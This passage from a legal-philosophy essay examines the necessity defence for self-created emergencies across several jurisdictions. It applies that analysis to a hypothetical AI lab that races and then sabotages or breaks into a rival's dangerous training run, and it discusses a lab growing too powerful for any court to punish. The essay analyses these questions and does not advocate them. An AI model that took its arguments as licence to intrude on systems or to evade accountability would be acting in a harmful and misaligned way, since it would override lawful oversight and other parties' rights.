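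Section 3.02(2) also leaves a gap for people who create the emergency on purpose. It mentions only the reckless and the negligent, and Robinson infers that the purposeful creator keeps the defence, which would put his grand schemer in a better position than the careless builder. A court could avoid this by relying on a general provision of the Code, under which proof of purpose also satisfies a requirement of recklessness or negligence. But the schemer would then lose the defence only for offences that require no more than recklessness, and would keep it against a charge of intentional arson for burning the farm. The prosecutor would have to prosecute him for lighting the first fire, which is why Alexander thinks the Code comes close to getting the problem right.

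Few Americans live under this rule exactly as the Institute wrote it. In 1985 Robinson listed Arkansas, Hawaii, Kentucky, Maine, Nebraska, New Hampshire and Pennsylvania as having it in some form. The Maine Legislature's *Competing harms* requires a danger of imminent physical harm to a person, so the builder could not plead necessity if only empty houses were at stake. The Hawaii State Legislature's *Choice of evils* follows the Code almost word for word on self-created emergencies. But according to the official commentary, the legislature also introduced a "reasonable man standard" in a neighbouring section, so negligence in bringing about the situation now appears to defeat the defence even for crimes that require intent. If that is right, the builder is no better off in Hawaii than in New York. As Hoffheimer argues in *Codifying Necessity*, the Code's version of the defence is "bad law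 almost everywhere", even though it dominates academic discussion.

### Germany: two sections, two answers

German criminal law separates justification from excuse more cleanly than American law does, and treats self-created emergencies differently under each. The University of Nottingham's *Necessity*, an online collection of provisions on the defence, includes an English translation of section 34 of the Criminal Code. Under that section, someone who averts an imminent danger to life, limb, property or another legal interest "does not act unlawfully" if the interest he protects substantially outweighs the one he harms and the act is an adequate means of averting the danger. The section contains nothing about who caused the danger.

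Most German lawyers conclude that a person who culpably caused the danger can still rely on section 34, although a court may consider his fault when it weighs the interests. The builder's defence should therefore succeed, because the villagers' lives and homes substantially outweigh a barn, and his carelessness does not reduce their value. He can still be charged separately with negligently starting the fire.

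Section 35 covers cases that fall outside section 34 because the interest saved does not clearly outweigh the one sacrificed. The textbook case is a shipwrecked sailor who pushes another man off a plank that can carry only one of them. His act is unlawful, but he acts "without guilt" if he is saving himself, a relative or someone close to him from a danger to life, limb or liberty. The excuse does not apply so far as he could be expected to accept the danger, in particular because he "caused the danger" himself. A sailor who sank the ship may therefore lose the excuse.

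Even then, the court may reduce the sentence, which caps a fixed prison term at three quarters of the usual maximum.

The two rules make sense together. If breaking the law was the right thing to do, its benefits go mostly to other people, and it would be strange to make them suffer for the rescuer's earlier mistake. An excuse protects the accused from blame for something he should not have done, so it is reasonable to ask whether he brought the pressure on himself. This reasoning is weaker when he acts to save someone else. If a father carelessly causes a fire and then breaks the law to save his daughter from it, she does not deserve to bear the danger, even if he does.

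Under section 228 of the German Civil Code, a person may damage or destroy a thing that itself threatens danger, if the damage is necessary and proportionate. He must pay compensation if he "caused the danger", in LawEuro's translation. The German verb, *verschuldet*, implies fault, whereas section 35 of the Criminal Code uses *verursacht*, which means simply that he caused it. The civil rule is therefore more lenient, at least in its wording. Either way the act stays lawful, and the actor's earlier conduct affects only who bears the cost. The barn did not itself threaten the village, so a different section would apply, under which the owner must tolerate the interference but may claim compensation. That is better for owners than *Surocco*, where they got nothing.

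### Canada: an emergency he should have seen coming

*Perka v The Queen* is useful here because the accused had very little moral claim to sympathy. They were smugglers who put ashore in Canada in bad weather. Their ship ran aground, and the captain, fearing it would capsize, had the marijuana unloaded. Prosecutors then charged the crew with importing it into Canada and possessing it for the purpose of trafficking.

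Justice Dickson let the defendants plead necessity although they were committing a crime, and he refused to adopt a broad rule against anyone at fault for the emergency. If the earlier conduct deserves punishment, he reasoned, courts can punish that conduct itself. He saw no basis for transferring that liability to the response, especially if that meant convicting someone because of negligence for an act the law would otherwise excuse. This reasoning strongly supports AI developers who plead necessity for dangers they helped cause.

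Dickson left one exception. If the accused knew, or should have known, that his conduct would probably lead to an emergency in which he would have to break the law, Dickson doubted that it was an emergency in the relevant sense. This exception comes from his view that necessity is an excuse for conduct that was not truly voluntary. *Necessity as a Justification*, a critique of the judgment by a law professor at Queen's University, traces the distinction between justifications and excuses to the American scholar George Fletcher.

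Negligence can therefore defeat the plea in Canada, but only if the accused should have foreseen that he would have to break the law. The builder should have realised that he might start a grass fire, but he had no particular reason to expect that he would have to demolish somebody's barn, so a court would probably let him plead necessity. A smuggler who set out in a ship that he knew to be sinking would have a weaker case. The Supreme Court of Canada still ordered a new trial in *Perka*, because the trial judge had not asked the jury to consider whether the crew had a reasonable legal way out.

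### Duress in England and at the International Criminal Court

English courts have mostly dealt with self-created emergencies as cases of duress, where someone commits a crime because another person threatens him with death or serious injury. The leading case is *R v Hasan*, decided in 2005 by the House of Lords, then the country's highest court. Hasan was a driver and minder for a woman who ran an escort agency. He said that her boyfriend, a violent drug dealer, had threatened to harm him and his family unless he burgled a house.

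The House of Lords restored his conviction for aggravated burglary. Lord Bingham held that the defence is unavailable to someone who voluntarily associates with criminals when he foresees, or ought reasonably to foresee, the risk that they will use threats of violence to compel him. He need not have foreseen being made to commit the kind of crime he did. Bingham treated duress as an excuse and said that the law should discourage people from associating with criminals.

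This rule is harsh because a person who was merely naive about his new friends loses the whole defence, even to a charge of an intentional crime. According to Robinson's survey, the Model Penal Code's section on duress is more lenient. Someone who negligently exposed himself to the threats loses the excuse only for offences of negligence, though he loses it completely if he was reckless.

*Hasan* would not cover the builder, since nobody threatened him and he had not joined a gang. English judges have extended duress to dangers that arise from circumstances, but the danger must be of death or serious injury, and it is not settled how far the exclusion in *Hasan* would apply to a careless person with no criminal associates. The builder has a simpler defence under the Criminal Damage Act 1971, which gives a person a lawful excuse if he destroys property to protect other property that he believes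 to be in immediate need of protection, by means that he believes to be reasonable. The Act sets no condition about how the danger arose.

According to the abstract of *Duress by threats in German law*, the German Criminal Code has no express rule for threats because the source of the danger is irrelevant to necessity, though scholars still dispute how to classify them. The Rome Statute, the 1998 treaty that set up the International Criminal Court, also treats threats and other dangers together. Article 31(1)(d) covers a person who acts under duress because of a threat of imminent death or serious bodily harm, whether the threat is made by other people or comes from circumstances "beyond that person's control". The person must act necessarily and reasonably, and must not intend to cause a greater harm than the one he seeks to avoid.

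The Statute contains no express rule about a person who helped to create the threat. The drafters did include such a rule for intoxication, in another paragraph of the same article, which excludes someone who got drunk knowing, or disregarding the risk, that he was likely to commit a crime within the Court's jurisdiction as a result. Either they wanted no such rule for duress or they thought the word "control" would cover these cases. The meaning of "control" is uncertain in a case like the builder's fire. The fire was beyond his control when he destroyed the barn, but an hour earlier he could have prevented it by parking somewhere else.

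The International Criminal Court tries only genocide, crimes against humanity, war crimes and aggression, so it would not hear a case about an ordinary barn. It might if the builder were a soldier in an occupied country and prosecutors treated the demolition as a war crime. He would then have to show that the fire threatened the villagers themselves, not just their houses.

### One barn, eight rules

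| Rule | What triggers the bar | Total or partial loss | Justification or excuse | The builder's defence for the barn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York, section 35.05(2) | Any fault | Total | Justification | Probably lost |
| Colorado, as of 1985 | Any conduct, even blameless | Total | Justification | Lost |
| Model Penal Code, section 3.02(2) | Recklessness or negligence | Partial: only for offences that require no more than that fault | Justification | Kept, if he uses the digger |
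| Germany, section 34 | Nothing in the text; fault may count in the weighing | Usually none | Justification | Kept |
| Germany, section 35 | Having caused a danger he could be expected to accept | Partial: conviction, perhaps with a lower sentence | Excuse | Not needed; covers only danger to himself or someone close |
| Canada, *Perka* | Foreseeable emergency that would require breaking the law | Total | Excuse | Probably kept |
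| England, *Hasan* | Voluntary association with criminals and a foreseeable risk of violent threats | Total | Excuse | Bar does not apply; separate statutory excuse |
| Rome Statute, Article 31(1)(d) | Nothing express; "beyond that person's control" may exclude self-made dangers | Total, if it applies | Elements of both | Uncertain |

Only the German code treats fault as irrelevant when the defence is a justification and important when it is an excuse. New York calls its defence a justification but denies it to anyone at all at fault for the emergency, even though the builder's act in the barn example was right whoever started the fire. Canada calls its defence an excuse but is much more forgiving of fault.

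The builder's results depend more on the state of mind the charge requires. Under the Code and in *Perka*, his negligence about the grass cannot make him guilty of an intentional crime, but New York's rule has no such safeguard.

### Federal law in the United States

Someone who breaks a federal law in the United States has a more basic problem, because it is uncertain whether federal courts may recognise necessity at all. Hoffheimer documents that the federal government has never enacted a necessity defence and most states have refused to. The federal defence rests on judges' decisions, and the Supreme Court has been careful not to endorse it.

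In *United States v. Bailey* (1980), several men had escaped from a jail in Washington, D.C., and stayed free for between one month and three and a half months. They said they had fled fires, beatings and threats. The Court said that the necessity defence traditionally applied when physical forces beyond a person's control made breaking the law the lesser evil, and gave the example of a man who destroys a dike to protect more valuable property from flooding. It held that the prisoners could not rely on duress or necessity because they had not shown any genuine effort to give themselves up once the danger had passed. The Court assumed, without deciding, that the defences were available in principle.

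In *United States v. Oakland Cannabis Buyers' Cooperative* (2001), a cooperative that supplied cannabis to patients, which California allowed and federal law did not, argued that seriously ill people needed the drug. Justice Thomas wrote that it was an open question whether federal courts ever have authority to recognise a necessity defence that Congress has not put into a statute. Federal crimes come from statutes, so on this view a judge who adds a defence may be overruling the legislature. The Court left the question open because Congress had already decided that cannabis had no medical benefit worth an exception outside approved research, and a court could not reweigh that decision. Three justices agreed with the result but objected that the Court had no need to cast doubt on the defence in general.

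Lower federal courts have continued to hear the plea, and many use a test that addresses self-created emergencies. In *United States v. Gant* (1982), a case about illegal gun possession, a federal appeals court required that the defendant had not recklessly or negligently put himself in a situation where he would probably have to commit the crime. Under this test, as under the Canadian rule, carelessness counts against a defendant only if it would probably force him to break the law. If the barn had stood on federal land, the builder could argue that parking in long grass does not usually force anyone to demolish a barn.

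In *Dixon v. United States* (2006), the Supreme Court held that a defendant who pleads duress to federal firearms charges must prove that the defence is more likely true than not. If courts treat necessity the same way, the builder would have to prove that he was not to blame for his predicament, whereas in New York the prosecution would have to prove that he was.

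## Forfeiture: losing the defence, or answering for the earlier act

The builder who knocks down a barn to stop a fire he caused would probably lose his defence in New York and keep it in Germany. Neither code includes a reason for its rule. People who support barring the defence usually give one of three reasons: nobody should profit from his own wrong, people would manufacture emergencies if there were no bar, and whoever caused an emergency is a poor judge of whether it is real. These are good reasons to treat the builder differently from a passing stranger who did the same, but weaker reasons to take away his defence, because a court could let him plead necessity for the barn and still punish him for the fire. Christopher (2017) reports in *Exculpation as Inculpation* that most criminal law theorists would take this approach, although he argues for the bar.

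### Profit, deterrence and bad judgment

Christopher traces the usual bar to the principle that people who contrive a defence have "unclean hands", and the arbitrators in the Enron case gave a similar reason for the bar in Article 25. That reason does not justify barring a person or state that did nothing wrong.

Even when the actor was at fault, it is often unclear what he gains from the defence. If the builder saves the village, the villagers benefit most. He escapes conviction for burning the barn, but he profits from that only if nobody holds him to account for the fire. The grand schemer does profit, because he wanted his enemy's farm gone. But if he lights the forest fire, goes home and leaves the fire brigade to burn the farm as a firebreak, he gets everything he wanted without needing a defence, so a court has nothing to refuse him. Robinson notes that existing law tends to reach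 the schemer only when he burns the farm himself. Similarly, if Lab A's racing alarmed a government into shutting down Lab B, Lab A would be rid of a competitor without having to plead anything. Anyone who objects to the profit has to look at what the schemer or the lab did earlier.

Deterrence is the more practical reason. In 1956 a Maine court worried about a "crafty criminal" who would plan a murder with a revolver in one hand and a quart of liquor in the other, so that he could plead drunkenness. Robinson accepts that refusing the defence might deter such a schemer. But it can only deter someone who is thinking about the defence when he creates the danger, and the builder looking for somewhere to park is not. A penalty for starting fires gives him a much better reason to read the signs. Frontier developers are somewhere between the builder and the schemer. They do not seem to be racing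 in order to create an emergency, but people who worry about AI have discussed pivotal acts for years, so a company might well foresee that it would one day want to plead necessity.

A bar on the defence does harm when it fails to deter, because it gives the fire-starter less reason to save the town and changes other people's rights. Robinson points out that if burning the field is unlawful, an owner who cares more about his crop than about the townspeople's lives may lawfully stop it. Robinson assumed that an innocent helper could still join in. Christopher (2011), in *Permissible Parts in Impermissible Wholes & Impermissible Parts in Permissible Wholes*, doubts this, because helping someone do an unjustified thing is generally unjustified too. He also asks why people may help with an act that others may lawfully resist. If he is right, under a bar Lab B's guards could lawfully fight off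 Lab A's attempt to prevent a catastrophe, and an outside engineer who helped Lab A would be committing a crime along with it.

The worry about bad judgment is reasonable. A company that wants a competitor gone may exaggerate the danger the competitor poses, and a company that fears blame may play down its own danger until only drastic measures are left. Robinson's example of someone who makes himself a bad judge is a police officer with poor eyesight who decides not to wear his glasses on duty, wrongly believes that a man he is arresting is threatening him with a gun, and kills him. In Robinson's view, the officer is guilty of reckless homicide if he knew, when he decided not to wear the glasses, that he might make such a mistake and kill someone as a result.

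The officer was wrong about the gun, though, whereas we are assuming that the emergency is real. The person who caused it has therefore judged it correctly this time, even if he is unreliable in general. His unreliability is a good reason to make him prove the danger with objective evidence, or to have somebody else check it. Those safeguards should apply equally to a competitor who played no part in the danger but would gain from exaggerating it. The person who caused a danger may also understand it best. The builder knows where the fire started, and Lab A may know more than any regulator about what B's training run could produce.

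### Alice and the dam

Alexander thinks self-created defences raise no theoretical problem under two-act analysis. Suppose Alice despises Ben and wants to flood his farm. She stands next to a valve that can turn the river onto the farm and uses a remote control to blow up a dam upriver from the farm and a town. Unless she turns the valve, the water will hit the town and kill people. She turns it and the farm floods. When prosecutors charge her with malicious destruction of property, she pleads that she chose the lesser evil.

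She turned the valve, and Alexander thinks the law should have allowed her to. He would still convict her for blowing up the dam, because she did it deliberately to flood Ben's farm. Turning the valve doesn't cancel that. Leaving it alone would arguably have been even worse.

Alexander treats excuses the same way. Frank wants to kill Frida, and so does the Mob. She knows how to keep the Mob out of her house, but she would let Frank in. Frank visits the Mob's headquarters hoping they will threaten to kill him unless he kills her, and they do. He then kills her under duress, and Alexander would allow him that excuse for the killing itself. But Frank began a murder when he set out for the headquarters, and he can be convicted for that.

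Robinson's version, which he calls "conduct-in-causing" analysis, tells a court how much to convict for. The court considers what the person thought about the later harm at the time he created the emergency:

- If he lit the forest fire so that someone would have to burn the farm, he is guilty of intentionally causing the farm's destruction.
- If he only knew that his fire might force someone to burn it, he is guilty of recklessly causing its destruction.
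- If he was not even negligent about the farm, he answers only for whatever offence he committed in starting the fire, and if that was no offence he answers for nothing.

The Model Penal Code also grades the defence by fault, but it looks at fault about the emergency, whereas Robinson looks at fault about the harm done in responding to it. The builder, who had no particular reason to foresee the loss of the barn, would probably be liable only for the fire. A speeding driver may have to choose between hitting two pedestrians and crashing into a grocery store. He is right to hit the store, but Robinson would still convict him of recklessly destroying property, because he knowingly put people and property at risk by speeding.

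Robinson argues that the schemer can be blamed for the loss of the farm, even if burning it was right, because nothing justified burning it when he lit the forest fire. The schemer therefore caused two harms, the forest fire and the firebreak that it made necessary. If courts convicted him only of an attempt, criminals could reduce their liability by first arranging a justification. The criminal law already punishes people who cause others to do harm innocently. When Robinson wrote, Colorado treated as a murderer anyone who lied under oath to get an innocent person executed, although the executioner did nothing unlawful. The schemer similarly causes harm through a justified act, in his case one he performs himself.

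Lab A's liability on this approach depends on what its directors foresaw while they were racing. If they knew they might have to sabotage a competitor, they were reckless about the resulting damage, and a court could convict them of causing it recklessly even though the sabotage itself was justified.

### Finding a crime in the earlier act

Christopher's main objection is that two-act analysis often gives a prosecutor nothing to charge. In his opening example, a man taunts someone into attacking him so that he can kill the attacker in self-defence. The taunt is lawful, the killing is justified, and the man intends to kill only when he is justified in doing so. It is hard to see how these add up to a crime.

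Finkelstein and Katz (2008) take the same point further in *Contrived Defenses and Deterrent Threats*. They argue that if we judge each act separately, the man who taunts causes himself to do something perfectly legitimate. Correctly applied, the approach that was supposed to convict schemers would acquit them. They also mention a customer who buys something valuable and then destroys it. Buying it made destroying it lawful, and nobody thinks he should go to prison.

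The puzzle seems to me much less troubling for necessity than for self-defence. The customer paid for what he destroyed, but the schemer's enemy lost his farm without agreeing to anything, and he had every right to keep it before the schemer lit the fire. In the taunting case, the person who dies was trying to kill someone unlawfully, so it is harder to name anyone with a complaint about the plan. If Lab A goaded Lab B into a dangerous run to have grounds for stopping it, Lab B would be somewhere between the enemy and the attacker, because it lost its project to a trick but also chose to endanger everyone.

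Christopher thinks he can solve the puzzle with the doctrine of conditional intent, since the man who taunts intends to kill only if the other man attacks. Under the Model Penal Code, for instance, a conditional purpose still counts as a purpose unless the condition removes the harm the law is meant to prevent. But he concludes that people who contrive defences to a wide variety of offences would still escape conviction under two-act analysis, whereas they could easily be convicted if the defence were simply barred.

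Finkelstein and Katz show how someone can escape liability for an offence despite being responsible for the earlier act that led to it. Their example is a burglar who arranges for someone to fire him out of a cannon and through the window of a jewellery shop. In the air he cannot control his movements, so he does not enter the shop voluntarily. He was fully responsible when he made the arrangements, but he was not entering a shop then. Homicide causes less difficulty because someone can kill by doing almost anything that leads to a death, whereas burglary requires a particular act. The legal philosopher Michael Moore regards this as a matter of how offences are drafted, since a person can take an object by causing it to move. Finkelstein and Katz reply that causing a burglary is different from committing one, both in ordinary language and in morality.

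The distinction matters for necessity too. Destroying a barn is like homicide, because someone can do it by starting a fire that makes it necessary to knock the barn down. Unauthorised access to a computer is more like burglary. If Lab A breaks into Lab B's systems to stop the run and a court accepts its plea of necessity, the prosecutor cannot easily base the charge on the earlier racing instead, because racing is not breaking into a computer.

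Robinson knew that the law does not always punish conduct that creates an emergency, so he proposed a general principle to cover it. He admitted that his proposed statutes raised questions about complexity and proof, and that the most promising answers had constitutional problems. Under his approach, a jury would have to decide what the schemer was thinking when he lit the fire, whereas a strict contribution bar requires it to find only that he lit it.

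But these objections concern what prosecutors can prove and what legislatures have written, and they do not show that Alice was wrong to turn the valve. Barring the defence makes her easier to convict by treating that act as the crime, although it was the best thing she did that day.

### Judging the whole plan

Finkelstein and Katz prefer to judge a plan as a whole and to judge its parts accordingly, so an act that would otherwise have been fine is wrong if it is part of a wicked plan. They favour something like the view of the German scholar Joachim Hruschka, who holds that people have a secondary duty not to create situations in which they would have to do something normally illegal. Someone who breaks that duty loses the defence.

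They support this with a comparison to threats. A man may not normally shoot a thief to save a television, but perhaps he may sincerely threaten to, since the threat will probably stop the theft without anyone getting hurt. If he may make the threat, perhaps he may also set up a gun that fires automatically. He is already allowed to hide his valuables on a dangerous mountain and leave them there when a thief announces that he will get them or die trying. And if an automatic gun is acceptable, it is hard to say why a man who has firmly made up his mind may not pull the trigger himself, even though the argument began by ruling that out. Finkelstein and Katz accept this conclusion if the threat and the shooting together are proportionate to what they protect, so nobody may threaten a nuclear strike to keep people off a lawn. In their view, the plan an act belongs to can justify an act that would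 otherwise be wrong or rule out one that would otherwise be permissible.

Christopher objects that one person can have both kinds of plan at once. Suppose an owner threatens to kill a thief if he steals. The owner expects the threat to work, but hopes it will provoke the thief into attacking, so that he can kill the thief in self-defence. The thief steals and attacks, and the owner kills him. The killing is permissible as the execution of a threat but impermissible as a contrived defence. Christopher concedes that such cases are unusual and that the comparison may hold in the vast majority of others. He returned to the question in a published reply, *The Contrived Defense and Deterrent Threat Doctrines* (2013).

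A more serious difficulty is that other people depend on the act in an emergency. If Alice's wicked plan makes it wrong for her to turn the valve, then she does wrong by saving the town, which is very hard to believe. Finkelstein and Katz say that a contrived plan should not always cancel the defence. Someone who starves himself until his life is in danger, so that he can steal a loaf of bread, may perhaps keep the defence. But they admit that they have not worked out these limits. If he keeps the defence because a loaf of bread is so small a matter, perhaps Alice should keep hers because a town is so large a one. The bar on contrived defences would then exclude little in the cases where necessity matters most.

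It is also unclear how a view about plans would apply to Lab A, which raced to build AI but, as far as anyone can tell, had no plan to stop a rival. Finkelstein and Katz say they treat people who merely foresee the conditions of their defence like people who contrive them. But someone who foresees an emergency without wanting it has no wicked plan that could taint what he does later.

### Provocateurs

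The best argument for forfeiture comes from self-defence. In *Provocateurs*, Ferzan takes a case from an American judge in which a white supremacist goes to the funeral of a black civil rights leader and shouts racist abuse at the mourners. They rush at him, and he draws a gun and kills several of them. The mourners are wrong to attack him, but it still seems he is not allowed to shoot. On Ferzan's account, someone who knowingly and unjustifiably creates the risk that another person will attack him forfeits his right to defend himself against that attack.

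If this is right, we cannot say that the provocateur's shooting was justified and punish him only for the abuse. Alexander disagrees. He considers Charles Bronson's character in the film *Death Wish*, who poses as an easy victim to kill the muggers who attack him. Suppose Bronson's gun jams and a bystander who knows the whole story is armed. Alexander thinks she may shoot the muggers to save Bronson, because even if he is culpable, he is less culpable than they are. If so, Bronson may shoot them for the same reason.

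Christopher describes a case that is harder for the two-act view to handle. A man uses a fake gun to convince another man that he is about to be killed. When the victim reaches for a real gun, the trickster shoots him. On Robinson's approach, as Christopher understands it, the trickster's shot is justified, so a bystander who had to shoot one of them would be required to shoot the innocent man. Alexander's version avoids this result. In his similar case, Bertha writes to Ben that she will kill him on sight, then shoots him first when he reaches for his gun in fear. Alexander thinks that her shot is at most excused, because Ben is innocent. An excuse does not oblige anyone to take her side, and she remains highly culpable for having written the letter.

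These disagreements have little effect on necessity. Ferzan thinks that aggressors and provocateurs change what they and their opponents owe each other, whereas necessity does not change the rights between two parties. She agrees with Alexander that we can analyse most other self-created defences in two stages, and she thinks that a man who recklessly starts a fire should clearly burn the firebreak, though he bears some responsibility for the loss. In his 2011 paper, Christopher also found that Robinson's approach might work better for necessity and the bar better for self-defence. He later preferred the bar because two-act analysis fails to cover some offences.

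Lab A could be seen as more like the funeral provocateur than the careless camper, since its racing may have frightened Lab B into the dangerous run. Ferzan's kind of forfeiture might then prevent Lab A from acting to protect its own staff or business from Lab B, but it would not stop the lab from protecting everyone else, because they have provoked nobody. The funeral provocateur, by contrast, is protecting himself. Ferzan also discusses Iago, whose lies about Desdemona lead Othello to kill her. She thinks that if Iago could have stopped Othello, he should have, even at a cost to himself.

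Ferzan thinks Bronson's conduct is wrong because a private person who sets up a temptation for someone else in order to judge how he responds is acting as a vigilante and taking over the state's role. A lab that baited a rival into a reckless run in order to shut it down would be doing the same. On her view, the baiting would be wrong even if the rival deserved to lose its project.

### What each rule does to the incentive to race

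An example with invented numbers in arbitrary units may help to separate the effect of barring the defence from the effect of punishing the earlier act. Suppose that staying out of a race is worth 12 to a company, and racing is worth 10. Racing also carries a 20 per cent chance of an emergency in which removing the rival would be worth 50 to the company, because it would eliminate both the danger and a competitor.

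| Rule | What the racer does in the emergency | What racing is worth | What staying out is worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Necessity freely allowed | Removes the rival | 10 + 0.2 × 50 = 20 | 12 |
| Necessity barred, with a penalty above 50 for removing the rival | Nothing | 10 | 12 |
| Necessity allowed, with a penalty of 45 for having created the emergency | Removes the rival | 10 + 0.2 × (50 − 45) = 11 | 12 |

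If necessity is freely allowed, the company races because of what it could gain from an emergency; without that possible gain, racing would pay less than staying out. The gain can affect its decision even if it isn't scheming to create an emergency. Barring the defence removes this incentive, but if the company races anyway and the emergency comes, nobody stops the rival. If the company can instead use the defence but must pay for having created the emergency, racing still pays less than staying out, and a company that has raced will still act to stop the rival.

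Any penalty above 40, not just 45, makes racing worth less than 12. A supporter of the bar could point out that a penalty of 45 for removing the rival would also leave racing worth 11, and the racer would still act. This holds only if lawmakers guess correctly how much the removal is worth to the racer. If it is worth 44, a penalty of 45 for the removal would prevent it. The same penalty for creating the emergency would not, because the racer owes that penalty whatever it does next and can still gain 44 by acting. For the same reason, lawmakers could raise the penalty for creating the emergency to 60. Racing would then be worth only 8, and the racer would still do better by removing the rival than by standing aside.

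The difference is larger if racing is valuable in itself, as frontier developers presumably think it is. Suppose racing is worth 13 before counting any emergency. Barring the defence leaves that value at 13, so the company races and does nothing when the emergency comes. A penalty of 60 for creating the emergency lowers the value of racing to 11, which is less than the value of staying out.

Christopher doubts that allowing the defence adds much incentive to save the town, because the fire-starter already wants to avoid answering for the deaths. He has a point. Suppose the law imposes a penalty of 60 for removing the rival and 30 for letting the disaster happen. The racer then loses 10 by acting and 30 by standing aside, so it acts even without the defence. But the penalty of 30 is an incentive only if a court would be left to impose it, which is true of a town fire but not of a catastrophe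 that killed everyone.

If the company's directors really expected to die in that catastrophe, 50 greatly understates the value to them of stopping it, and they would act whatever the law was. A bar would have most effect on people who were unsure, such as an engineer who half believes in the danger and does not want to go to prison. That would help filter out flimsy claims of emergency, but here we are assuming the claim is true, and the engineers' hesitation could mean that nobody stops the run.

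Robinson and Alexander also differ on this example. On Robinson's approach, part of the fire-starter's punishment is for the loss of the farm, and if he was merely reckless, he escapes that part when nobody burns it. So he has a small reason to hope that nobody makes the firebreak, though he risks a much heavier punishment if the town burns. Alexander thinks that outcomes do not affect a person's culpability, so the punishment for the first act is the same whatever happens afterwards, as the third row of the table assumes.

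### When nobody pays the penalty

The figure in the third row also holds only if the company always pays the penalty, which is doubtful. Suppose there is only a one in three chance that it will, because the case is hard to prove or the company has no money left. The expected penalty then falls from 45 to 15, and racing is worth 10 + 0.2 × 35 = 17. To bring that back below 12, lawmakers would need a penalty of more than 120, which a bankrupt company could not pay either. Prosecutors may also be too grateful to want to charge a company that has just prevented a catastrophe, and jurors too grateful to want to convict it.

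There may also be no earlier offence to punish, because building AI models faster than a competitor is generally lawful, unlike lighting forest fires or blowing up dams. If no law covers the racing, the penalty is zero and racing is worth 20 again, as if necessity were freely allowed. Robinson's principle could help in some cases, because it would make a person liable for a harm he recklessly brought about even if his earlier conduct was not an offence. But a court cannot apply that principle until a legislature adopts it, and would then still have to find that the company foresaw what it might end up doing to its rival.

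This is the strongest argument for barring frontier developers from the defence. If the law has no other way to deal with the years of racing, refusing the plea may be the only way left to hold the company responsible for them. But it is a poor substitute, because the company would be convicted for a later act that was right on account of earlier conduct that broke no law, and the threat of conviction would be strongest just when everyone else needed the company to act. It would be better to make the dangerous kind of racing unlawful, early enough for companies to know the penalty before they race.

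Finally, the company might end up beyond the reach of any court. A lab that has disabled its most dangerous competitor may be the only one with the most capable AI, and it may be too powerful for a government to punish or so useful that a government would not want to punish it. Neither the penalty for creating the emergency nor the bar on the defence would then deter the lab, because both depend on a court that can convict it. The lab would act, and racing would be worth 20 under all three rules. A penalty would affect such a company only if it had paid before the emergency, for example by depositing a large sum with a government that would keep it if an emergency occurred.

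## The duty to avert a danger one has created

Christopher doubted that a fire-starter needs the necessity defence as an incentive to save the town, since he will want to avoid being held responsible for the deaths. In England and most American states, a stranger who could put out a small fire with one bucket of water commits no crime by walking past it, but someone who started the fire usually has a legal duty to act. Any rule that takes away his defence is therefore awkward, because the law would require him to end the danger while threatening to punish him if he broke a rule to do so.

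### The smouldering mattress

A homeless man named Miller fell asleep with a lit cigarette in an empty house where he was squatting. He woke to find the mattress on fire, moved to the next room and went back to sleep. He told the police that he had nothing to put the fire out with, so he left it. The fire damaged the house, and a court convicted him of arson.

The House of Lords decided Miller's appeal in *Regina Respondent and Miller Appellant* (1983). The prosecution faced a difficulty because Miller was asleep when the mattress caught fire, so he had no guilty state of mind at that moment. Once he understood what was happening, he merely failed to act, which criminal law rarely punishes. The judges upheld the conviction, and Lord Diplock saw no rational reason why a crime could not consist of failing to take measures within one's power "to counteract a danger that one has oneself created",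 as long as the person has the state of mind the offence requires when he fails to act.

Miller may have been careless to smoke in bed, but the prosecution did not have to prove that. American civil law does not require fault at the start either, at least according to the Restatement (Third) of Torts, the American Law Institute's summary of the law on civil wrongs. Jotwell, a website where law professors review legal scholarship, explains the rule in section 39. A person whose earlier conduct creates a continuing risk of physical harm must take reasonable care to prevent or minimise the harm, even if that conduct was "not tortious", so long as the harm is of a type characteristic of the conduct. For example, a doctor who fitted a patient with the Dalkon Shield, a contraceptive device, before anyone knew it was dangerous did nothing wrong at the time, but must warn the patient once the danger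 comes to light.

Abraham and Kendrick (2019), in *There's No Such Thing as Affirmative Duty*, argue that failing to avert a danger one has created is conventional negligence and needs no special category. This is plausible, since a driver whose car stalls and who does nothing to warn the traffic behind is still being careless about his driving, even though he is no longer moving. On this view, he is still under the duty everyone has not to injure people, rather than a special duty to rescue them.

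German criminal law calls this source of duty *Ingerenz*, meaning prior dangerous conduct. Under section 13 of the Criminal Code, someone who fails to prevent a harm can be liable as if he had caused it, but only if he was legally responsible for preventing it. Courts accept that creating the danger can make him responsible. They usually require the earlier conduct to have breached a duty, though he need not have been to blame for the breach. In 1990 the Federal Court of Justice held the directors of a leather spray manufacturer responsible for failing to recall a product that was making customers ill, without having to find that they had been careless in selling it. A company that had raced lawfully to build AI might therefore have no such duty under German law but still have one under section 39.

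None of these people had to harm anyone else to do what the law required. Miller could have called the fire brigade, and the doctor could have telephoned the patient. The builder's position is harder because he can stop his fire only by knocking down somebody else's barn.

### The surgeon who poisoned his patients

Perhaps the duty to end a danger permits the person who caused it to do things that nobody else may do. In *The Trolley Problem*, the moral philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson (1985) imagines a surgeon with five dying patients, two of whom need a lung, two a kidney and one a heart. A healthy young man with the right blood type comes in for his yearly check-up. The surgeon asks for his organs, and he refuses. Everyone Thomson asked agreed that the surgeon may not cut him up, even to save five people.

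Thomson then adds that the patients are dying because of the surgeon. He was overworked and carelessly gave them a drug that made their organs fail. In a worse version he poisoned them deliberately, because they had named him in their wills, and now he repents. If he does nothing he will have murdered five people, whereas if he operates he will have killed one.

Thomson thinks the surgeon still may not operate. The young man has a right not to be killed, and the prospect of saving five lives does not override it when the surgeon is blameless. If the surgeon poisoned the five, his only further reason to operate is that it would improve his own "moral record", and the young man should not have to die for that.

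The surgeon surely has a duty to save the people he poisoned, yet he may not use the only means that would work. So a person can have a duty to end a danger without being permitted to do what is needed to end it. This weakens the objection that the law could not sensibly give Alice a duty to turn the valve and also forbid her to turn it. If Alice may turn the valve, it must be for some reason besides her duty.

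Thomson was puzzled by the importance of timing in her own account. She describes a second surgeon who must choose now between giving chemical X to five people and cutting up one. She thinks he may cut up the one, although the first surgeon, who gave chemical X last autumn, may not. She reasons that a person can choose only among the options still open to him, and the first surgeon can no longer choose not to poison anyone.

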